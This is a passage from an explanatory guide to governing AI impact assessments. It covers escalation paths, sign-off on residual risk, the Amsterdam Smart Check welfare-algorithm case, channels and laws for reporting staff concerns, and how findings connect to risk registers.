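The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Signing it is voluntary and can help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the models that could cause the largest-scale harm, splits responsibility for risk into four parts. The right-hand column below adapts these parts to the employer.

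| Responsibility | Who has it under the code | Who might have it at the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The board's audit committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research | The head of recruitment |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer | The head of compliance, who is the reviewer's boss |
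| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit | The internal auditor, who checks whether findings really follow the path |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on this split because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The report analyses the legal meaning of the text, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. It also covers the code's requirement to give people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even an independent reviewer can do little without access to the system and enough time to review it.

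The most important distinction in the table is probably between ownership and support. The head of recruitment has to manage the harm day to day, but someone else needs to be able to say that it isn't under control. Small firms will struggle to fill all four roles. The code lets them give oversight mainly to one board member. A firm of ten people whose founder sets every deadline may have to pay an outsider to review its findings.

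### Microsoft's process

Microsoft says its escalation process starts with the impact assessment, in which a team checks whether any of the system's uses are sensitive. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a small set of factual questions before a release, and an automatic process sends them the requirements that match the product's level of risk. The company has added quality controls to check that this matching works.

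A project also goes to the Sensitive Uses team, part of the company's Office of Responsible AI, if a foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alert system could
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could if it deterred people from assembling.

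Including foreseeable misuse is a good choice because it keeps teams from avoiding the review by leaving a likely use out of their plans. The hospital algorithm that passed over Black patients would have met the first criterion.

In 2025, Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance on new capabilities that existing policy may not cover, such as agents that operate a computer.

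Each part of the business has a corporate vice president on the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the reviewers. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council's quarterly oversight meetings. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board. Because the council meets only quarterly, it can set policy and hear about the hardest cases, but most disputes about an imminent release have to be settled elsewhere.

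Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or other forms of autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. Staff also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance. Together, that is about nine sensitive cases and 48 generative AI cases a week, which helps explain why Microsoft automated the sorting.

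In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if its process for the most advanced models finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy certain applications. But the case numbers are counts of submissions, so outsiders can't tell from them how often reviewers changed, delayed or stopped anything.

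Microsoft's council also seems closer to ownership than to oversight in the code's terms. Its members include the people who run engineering and sales, and Scott is also executive vice president of AI. That gives the council the power to act, but it leaves most of the oversight to the board committee.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, found limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to findings about biological risks before and after release.

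### The possible decisions

A committee that can only approve or reject will approve nearly everything, because rejection is so drastic. It needs more choices:

| Decision | What it could mean for the screening tool | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Retrain the model on recruiters' careful judgements instead of past hires | The team is short of time and tests the new model less thoroughly than the old one |
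| Narrow the use | Let the tool rank applications but not reject any | Recruiters stop reading halfway down the list |
| Release with conditions | Launch in one region while recruiters read every rejected application | The conditions lapse when recruiters get busy |
| Delay | Wait for test results from a larger sample | The team comes back with the same evidence |
| Stop | Go back to having recruiters read everything | Nobody checks whether the recruiters are any fairer |

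A summary of ISO/IEC 42005 by Nemko, a certification body, describes an approval process in which organisations modify or discontinue a system with unacceptable risks before they deploy it. A redesign addresses the cause of the harm, so the committee should consider it first if there is time. Restricting how the system is used takes less work, but it works only if people respect the restriction.

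Committees like to release with conditions because the lead can launch and the reviewer gets a promise that the problem will be addressed. Each condition needs an owner, a date and a consequence, such as "If the gap is still above two points on 1 June, the tool stops rejecting anyone." Ideally, an engineer builds the switch-off into the tool so that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the condition.

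### Who accepts the remaining harm

Suppose the team retrains the model and the wrongful rejection rate falls to 8% for the minority group but stays at 7% for everyone else. The tool would still wrongly reject about 1,420 qualified people a year, 160 of them from the minority group. Someone has to accept this residual risk in writing before launch.

The person who signs to accept the remaining harm needs the authority to stop the release and the money to remedy it later. The head of recruitment can recommend acceptance but shouldn't sign, for the same reason the project lead shouldn't. The more serious the remaining harm, the more senior the signatory should be, and the organisation can write the required seniority into the grid it uses to combine severity and likelihood.

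When an executive accepts a financial risk for the company, the company bears any loss. In this case the applicants would be harmed, and they haven't agreed to the risk. By signing, the executive takes responsibility for the harm, but can't consent to it on the applicants' behalf or make unlawful discrimination lawful. The employer should offer the applicants something in return, at least a quick appeal to a person who can reverse the decision.

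Sign-off is also a weak check if it can accept whatever risk remains. The code of practice requires a developer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and proceed only if the risk meets the criteria.

The code is also a good guide to what the record should contain. It requires developers to give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how they made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. For the second item, the employer might write, "We accept this because recruiters read every rejected application. If they have less than three minutes for each, this decision lapses." The record should also identify the version of the system, the options the committee turned down and anyone who dissented, so that a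 stranger can work out what the signatory knew when signing.

Records often leave out the choices behind a result. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that AI developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena proposes adding a public taxonomy of such choices so that outsiders could see them. On a smaller scale, the employer's record should name the person who chose the limit of two percentage points and give the reason.

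### Publishing the result and handing over

Some organisations, such as Canadian federal departments, must publish their results, but many can choose whether to. Signatories to the code of practice publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 recommends making the documentation of the process available to interested parties "where appropriate". An organisation could read either text as allowing it to publish nothing.

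A useful summary for applicants would cover what the tool does, whom it could harm and how, what the employer decided, how much harm remains and how to appeal. The employer can leave out personal details and anything that would help an attacker. It should include the harms, which the officials who released the GovGPT assessment left out, because applicants need that information most.

Staff may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their work. The employer can keep the full record internal and publish a shorter version, as long as the reviewer, not the communications department, confirms that the two are consistent.

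After the launch, the project team moves on to other work, and its knowledge of the findings tends to go with it. Each open finding should therefore pass to a named person in operations who has a measure, a limit, a schedule for checking and the authority to switch the tool off. That person should be able to refuse the handover if, for example, the tool's logs don't allow anyone to compare rejections across groups. Nobody could then monitor the gap, and it's better to discover that before launch. Operations staff also need to know what to do when a measure crosses its limit outside working hours. Microsoft, for example, has written incident response playbooks on 13 topics for its own staff.

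### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm shows how this process can work and where it can fail. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and its account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

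The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, which included assets and previous benefits but not gender, nationality or age. The city did a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment (IAMA) and an ethics review, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

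The Participation Council, a committee of 15 people including welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure probably understates what the city was looking for, since the model was also meant to find honest mistakes. Still, the council was questioning whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, which bias tests could not settle.

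The city went ahead and tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the joint story give these results:

| | First model | After correction | Pilot, June to August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones | Almost equal | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often |
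| Gender | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women | Bias against men remained | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men |

The comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. For the first model, this was 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. Other measures give very different results. Among people whose applications didn't need investigating, the model flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch, which makes the non-Dutch rate about 70% higher. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was harder on the Dutch. The city chose its measure for a sensible reason, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

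To correct the bias, the team gave some training cases more weight than others. For example, it reduced the weight of non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation. This worked for nationality, but the team didn't try to correct other biases, and Lighthouse Reports found the gap for full-time parents grew. The city said it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

The pilot then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Part of the reason may be that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the score at which the model flagged someone could have fixed that, but the reversal of the biases is harder to explain.

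These figures have some limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The published accounts also disagree about the pilot. In the joint story, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare its results with theirs.

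Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

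Several parts of the escalation path worked. The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, and it kept measuring after the model passed its tests. The decision went to someone who had to defend it in public and who could overrule the people who built the system. The city also gave journalists its code and documents, so outsiders can check the story.

The council's objection fared worse. It led to changes in the model, but the project continued for another 20 months before it stopped, partly over a risk the council had raised. Members of the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. When the people a system will affect object to its purpose, their objection should go straight to someone like Groot Wassink, with a deadline for a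 written answer. Having that argument in 2022 would also have cost less money.

Stopping didn't make the process fair, either. The city went back to using caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Whoever decides to stop a system should therefore also make someone responsible for addressing the old process's faults by a set date.

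### Signs of a broken path

Outsiders can often tell that an escalation path is broken without seeing the findings. One sign is a committee that first meets after the company has announced the launch date. Another is a cluster of findings rated just below the threshold, particularly if the ratings were lowered in the final week. Other signs are conditions of approval that are months overdue while the system runs as usual, and a product owner who also accepted the residual risk.

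A committee that has never delayed or stopped anything deserves a closer look, though it isn't necessarily failing. Teams may be fixing problems early because they know the committee will ask about them. In that case, the records will show designs that changed after a review. If they show only approvals, the committee is probably a formality.

The most serious fault is that findings never reach anyone able to stop a release. An auditor can test for this by choosing the three worst findings of the past year and asking the executive who approved each affected release to describe the finding. If the executive has never heard of it, the auditor can find where it stopped by working back through the reporting chain and asking each person what they received and passed on.

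## Reporting a concern outside the assessment

The assessment is the best place to raise most concerns. Staff are expected to record possible harms on its form, so an engineer who enters one is doing her job, not making trouble. Someone named in the escalation path must answer her, and an auditor can still read the finding a year later. Mentioning the harm in casual conversation offers none of these advantages.

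The project team usually owns the assessment form, and the team's leader can reword a finding or lower its rating. A concern may also be about the assessment itself, for example that someone kept changing a test until the system passed, and few forms have a place to record that. The person who would write the finding may also depend on the project lead for their pay or visa, and may decide to leave the table of harms unchanged.

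ISO/IEC 42001 has a separate control for reporting concerns, with guidance in section B.3.3. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the guidance on impact assessment (B.5.2) lists "documentation, reporting and communication" among the elements an assessment process can include, with a cross-reference to B.3.3. An easy way to act on this is to print the details of the reporting channel on the assessment form, where people will see them when they are most likely to need them.

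### Why people keep quiet

In 2023, David Gray Widder and colleagues published a study of software engineers' ethical concerns, based on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Many participants easily recognised problems but lacked the power to resolve them. Some couldn't risk their jobs, and others worked for organisations that had little reason to listen. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to spot ethical issues is not enough.

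Sanna Ali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year after interviewing people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Companies put product launches ahead of ethics work, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Neither study used a random sample, so they are better at explaining why people stay silent than at measuring how often they do. Both also came out before any major AI developer had published its policy on raising concerns. There is little newer evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, surveyed some of them in 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes one who thought a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if people felt certain they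 were allowed to use it, but one quotation can't show how common that view is. Elsewhere, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their companies' policies. That is plausible, but AIWI has a stake in the claim because it campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

An organisation therefore needs, at least, to protect staff from reprisal and give them a reason to believe that a report will change something.

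### The eight functions

Section B.3.3 lists eight functions that a reporting mechanism should fulfil. The standard doesn't give examples or time limits, so those in this table are illustrations.

| Function | What it could look like | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, anonymity or both | A web form that needs no login and lets the investigator send questions to an anonymous reporter | Most reports come from people who have already resigned |
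| Open to employees and contractors, and promoted to both | Contract testers get the link on their first day | Contractors have never heard of it |
| Qualified staff | One person who can read a test report and another who knows employment law | A report about a model comes back marked "no misconduct found" |
| Powers to investigate and resolve | The investigator can get test logs directly and reopen an assessment | The investigator has to ask the project lead for a summary |
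| Timely escalation to management | An executive outside the project hears of a serious report within two days | The executive first hears of it from a journalist |
| Protection from reprisal | Someone checks the pay, ratings and duties of the people involved after three, six and twelve months | People who report concerns tend to leave within a year |
| Reporting that preserves confidentiality | Management gets a quarterly summary that merges very small categories | The summary mentions "an engineer in Lisbon", and there is only one |
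| Response within an appropriate time | The reporter gets an acknowledgement within a week and news every month | The reporter hears nothing and goes to a regulator |

The power to investigate is probably the easiest function to leave out, because granting it takes some control away from the people who run projects. Without it, the other seven functions achieve little. If a channel can only pass messages to the project lead, an engineer who uses it will get the same answer as before, even if the channel is confidential, friendly and prompt.

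The protection from reprisal also covers investigators. A compliance investigator who reopens an assessment a week before launch may become as unpopular as the person who reported the problem, and may need the same checks on pay and duties.

A note in the standard allows a company to use its existing fraud hotline for AI concerns too. But the staff who answer it may be used to reports about expenses and harassment. The company can test how they would cope by submitting a realistic report about a model and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who understands it.

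### What ISO 37002 adds

B.3.3 is less than a page long and recommends that organisations also consider ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021). ISO 37002 is a full guide to handling reports in any kind of organisation. It divides the work into receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case.

It defines wrongdoing broadly, as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". The examples include discrimination and risks to human rights, and the harm can be in the future. An engineer therefore doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a law or been hurt yet. She needs a reasonable belief that her information is true, one that someone else in her position would share.

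The guide also distinguishes confidential reports from anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it but tells only those who need to know, unless the reporter agrees to wider disclosure or the law requires it. If the report is anonymous, even the recipient doesn't know who made it. Anonymity is safer for the reporter if it works, but it often fails in a small team, where colleagues can guess who saw the result. Anonymity also makes it harder to ask the reporter questions or to notice that someone has started to treat them badly.

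ISO calls such treatment "detrimental conduct". The term covers dismissal, poor performance ratings, changed duties, isolation and failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm to the reporter, so an organisation can't satisfy this guidance just by promising not to fire anyone.

### One concern, two routes

An engineer working on the employer's job-screening tool compares its errors across groups and finds that it wrongly rejects qualified minority applicants at a rate five percentage points higher than other qualified applicants. She enters this in the assessment as a finding and attaches her results. If the project lead sends it up the escalation path, she doesn't need to report it through another channel.

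The lead could instead ask a colleague to rerun the test and count applicants as qualified only if they resemble the employer's past hires. This shrinks the gap to 1.5 points, below the two-point threshold. The lead puts the new figure in the assessment, deletes the old one and marks the finding as resolved. The committee still looks at the tool, as it does at every hiring system, but sees no sign of a problem in its papers. The engineer could complain openly to the reviewer, but the lead will write her annual appraisal in three weeks.

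She files a concern report instead. She gives the dates of both tests, says where the results are stored, and explains that the definition of "qualified" changed between the tests. She doesn't speculate about the lead's motives, since she doesn't know them and the investigator doesn't need them. She asks for confidentiality rather than anonymity because only three people saw the first result.

The report goes to the internal auditor, who has no part in approving releases. He acknowledges it the next day. Because the launch is two weeks away, he treats the report as urgent and has the release put on hold. To protect the person who raised the concern, he requests all the test logs from several projects. The lead would guess who she was if the request covered only this one test.

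The logs match her account. The lead says the team only had time to use data on past hires, which may be true. Even so, the assessment should have included both results and the reason for the change. The auditor orders a correction and sends her original finding to the committee. He leaves the committee to decide whether a five-point gap is acceptable, because that is its job. Before closing the case, he tells the engineer what he found and arranges for another manager to write her appraisal.

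A concern report sends the issue back to the assessment. It can restore a finding that someone has suppressed, but people with authority over the tool still have to rate the finding and respond to it. If the auditor decided the rating and response instead, staff would have a reason to skip the assessment whenever they expected to lose an argument there.

### A channel for outsiders

A rejected applicant can't use the staff channel and may not know that the tool exists. Another control in ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.3, covers people like her. It says the organisation "shall provide capabilities for interested parties to report adverse impacts". (An organisation can leave a control out if it justifies the omission.)

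The employer could include a link for reporting concerns in the rejection email, with a sentence explaining that software scored the application. The link should work for someone who has no account and doesn't know what went wrong. "I have done this job for nine years and your system rejected me in four minutes" is a useful report, even though it doesn't mention bias.

Someone has to compare concerns reported outside the assessment with the assessment's findings. Forty complaints together might reveal a difference between groups that no single applicant could see. If complaints go only to a customer service team that measures how fast it closes them, the people responsible for the assessment will probably never hear about the pattern.

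AI developers have similar channels. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, users of the company's services can email it about safety issues and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). Such a channel suits users better than people like the applicant, who are affected by a system someone else uses.

### What the law protects

An employer can break its own promise of protection, so staff also need to know what legal protection they have. The main laws and proposals differ in whom they protect and what they let people report.

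| Law | Status | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most powerful models who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | In force | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law |
| Whistleblowing Directive (EU) | In force, and has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, among others | Suspected breaches of EU law in listed areas |
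| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, still in a Senate committee in June 2026 | Employees who work on AI | Violations of law, and serious dangers even if legal |

SB 53 would not help the engineer. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an ordinary employer hasn't. The harm also falls outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

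California's general law would probably protect her, because discrimination in hiring can be illegal and she can report it to her managers or a government agency. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bars employers from retaliating against employees who oppose unlawful discrimination. So an engineer with a familiar kind of concern can be better protected than a safety researcher who finds a new danger that no law mentions.

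SB 53 reduces that difference, but only for the largest dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify, while New York's law can protect someone who reports that a single person is in significant danger. It is also unclear which employees count as dealing with critical safety risks. SB 53 does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism of such late amendments.

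The law's procedures are better than its scope. According to the text published by FindLaw, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must have an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Any employer could copy these rules. If a case reaches court, the employee must show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

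Employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe the report. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and not be protected by this section of the law. Fines for retaliation are only $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. It is also unclear what California's Attorney General could do about a danger that breaks no law, though the office is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

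The EU's rules cover more people. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Whistleblowing Directive, explain that organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The reporter can go to a public authority without using the internal channel first, or use both at once. If she then suffers a detriment, the employer must prove that the report wasn't the reason. She is fully protected in going to the press only in certain cases, such as when nobody has acted on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. A 2024 review by the European Commission found that several countries had written parts of the Directive into national law poorly, so it is worth getting legal advice before reporting.

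If the engineer worked in the EU, it would be harder for her to call the gap a breach of the AI Act before December 2027, when the Act's rules for hiring systems start to apply. She might do better to report a breach of data protection law, which the Directive already covers. Employment discrimination isn't among the areas that Koivula and Koch list, though national laws can go further than the Directive.

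The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other systems the Office supervises, can report breaches in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says they can stay anonymous while they answer questions through a secure inbox. According to AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with anyone else. People outside the EU can use the channel, but they don't get the EU's protection from retaliation. The Office probably doesn't supervise the screening tool, so it would probably refer the engineer to a national authority.

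Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. This is reasonable for a company's customers, but it could deter a job applicant who hopes to apply again.

The US has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that existing protections mostly depend on reporting a specific kind of wrongdoing, which many AI safety warnings don't involve. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered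 retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, now including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger protections, argue that the "substantial and specific" standard is well tested, because federal law has used it for government employees for decades. That is a good reason to prefer it to SB 53's standard, which depends on a count of deaths that an employee can hardly estimate for a new kind of risk.

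### Two developers' policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on raising concerns. OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so, in October 2024, after a dispute over contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The revised version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers workplace conduct, business practices, and the safety and societal impact of the company's technology. It offers ways to report anonymously and prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy of its kind among leading AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging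 the response to its own advice.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared developers in November 2025. It has since published one on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hadn't published. But the policy seems to let outside research partners and evaluators report too, which SB 53 doesn't require. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company, NAVEX. They also have an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

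If the engineer found a similar gap in a product at OpenAI, the company's policy would clearly cover her concern as a societal impact. At Anthropic, she would probably have to use the forum or an unpublished policy, because a discriminatory hiring tool is unlikely to breach rules about severe risks. Even when a narrow policy has well-designed procedures, staff must work out which category their concern belongs to before they can report it.

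A published policy also doesn't show how a company treats people who report concerns under it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies could help by publishing how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer them and how many lead to a change.

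### Why employers want limits

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff can report and to whom. A report about an AI system can reveal trade secrets, an unfixed security flaw or the medical details of job applicants. A false accusation can damage a colleague's career, and even honest mistakes take up an investigator's time.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to keep such details off social media but a weak reason to stop people from contacting a regulator. Under the EU Directive, someone can disclose a trade secret if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Most reports also require less confidential information than employers fear. The engineer's report requires two error rates and a change of definition,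 but no applicants' names. Employers worried about leaks should first make their internal reporting channel worth using.

False reports are easier to deal with if the rules separate lies from mistakes. An employer can discipline someone who knowingly makes a false accusation. If it also punishes people who turn out to be wrong, only those with proof will come forward, and proof is often in logs they can't open. The engineer might have been wrong. The team could have had a good reason for the new definition and recorded it in a document she hadn't seen. The auditor would then have spent a few days finding this out, with little harm to anyone. ISO 37002 includes guidance on protecting the subject of a report and allows an employer to deal with a reporter's unrelated misconduct.

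There is also some evidence that employers shouldn't fear a large number of reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from US companies, using data from NAVEX, and found that firms whose staff used the reporting system more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits, because well-run firms may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. Few of the reports can have been about AI. Still, an organisation that runs hundreds of AI systems and receives no concerns about them in a year should check whether its staff know the channel exists.

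## Connecting the assessment to risk management frameworks

Whether anyone acts on a finding often depends on the organisation's risk managers, because they advise top management on which problems to spend money on. They usually keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. A finding left off the register may never get a budget. Findings can also be recorded there in a way that makes them look trivial.

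### Two points of view

Risk management starts from the organisation and its objectives, while an impact assessment starts from the people a system affects, whatever the organisation is trying to achieve. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), covers the effects of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives.

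Suppose an energy company lets an AI agent disconnect households that haven't paid their bills. The agent first checks a list of customers who depend on powered medical equipment, such as oxygen concentrators, but the list is incomplete, so the company expects the agent to cut off about two such households a year by mistake. Each mistake would cost €600 in compensation and reconnection, and one in twenty might end in a death and a €400,000 settlement. The expected cost is about €41,000 a year, while the agent saves €3 million in wages. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would probably call this a low risk.

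For someone on oxygen, a power cut can be fatal. If the register contains only "wrongful disconnection, €41,000, low", a manager reading it won't learn that anyone could die. The entry could also lead the company to the wrong remedy, such as buying insurance or rewriting its terms of service, which would lower the €41,000 without preventing any disconnections. The figure also understates harm to the people least able to complain, because a family that doesn't know it can claim compensation costs the company nothing. A scandal could cost far more than €41,000, but only after someone has been hurt.

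The word "risk" adds to the confusion because, as ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges, some standards use it only for bad outcomes, such as injuries, while others use it for any departure from an organisation's objectives. A safety engineer and a finance director could therefore disagree about whether the agent is "low risk" without noticing that they mean different things. Treating good and bad effects as the same kind of thing can also lead people to weigh the company's €3 million in savings against the harm, even though the harm falls on the household.

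The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk in a way that brings the two viewpoints closer together. Its definition combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, and counts harm to individuals, groups and society as well as to organisations. The danger to the household is therefore a risk even if it costs the company nothing. A company using the ISO definition can get much the same result by adopting an objective such as "no customer loses power to medical equipment".

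### How the two processes exchange results

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds advice about AI where its drafters thought it necessary, but adds none on the principle that risk management should be part of everything an organisation does. ISO/IEC 42005 fills some of this gap. Its Annex B, about two pages long, covers how risk management differs from impact assessment and which risk management principles apply to both. Under clause 5.3 of the final draft, organisations should also document how they connect the two. According to techUK, a British technology trade association, the guidance contrasts system-level effects with organisation-level effects, and potential events with their likelihood.

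The list of steps in ISO/IEC (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, runs from setting criteria to monitoring. At the energy company, the exchange might go like this:

1. Before anyone looks at the agent, the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It can tolerate losses of up to €100,000 a year on a project. For harm to people it sets a separate limit, that no one should foreseeably lose power to medical equipment.
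2. The assessment team passes on the consequences: who could lose power, what would happen to them, and how quickly someone would have to reconnect them. The risk managers keep the team's wording.
3. The risk managers look for causes, such as an out-of-date list or a customer who moved house last week. ISO/IEC 23894 has an annex of common risk sources that can help with this.
4. They then estimate the likelihood. Of 50,000 overdue accounts a year, 400 belong to households with someone who depends on powered equipment, and the list misses 40 of them. The agent disconnects 5% of overdue accounts, so it would cut off about two of the 40.
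5. They compare the result with both criteria. The finding is well within the financial limit and fails the limit for harm to people.
6. The company chooses a treatment. A phone call before each disconnection would identify four-fifths of the missing households, which leaves one mistake every two and a half years. This still fails, so the company takes away the agent's power to disconnect anyone and has an employee visit first.
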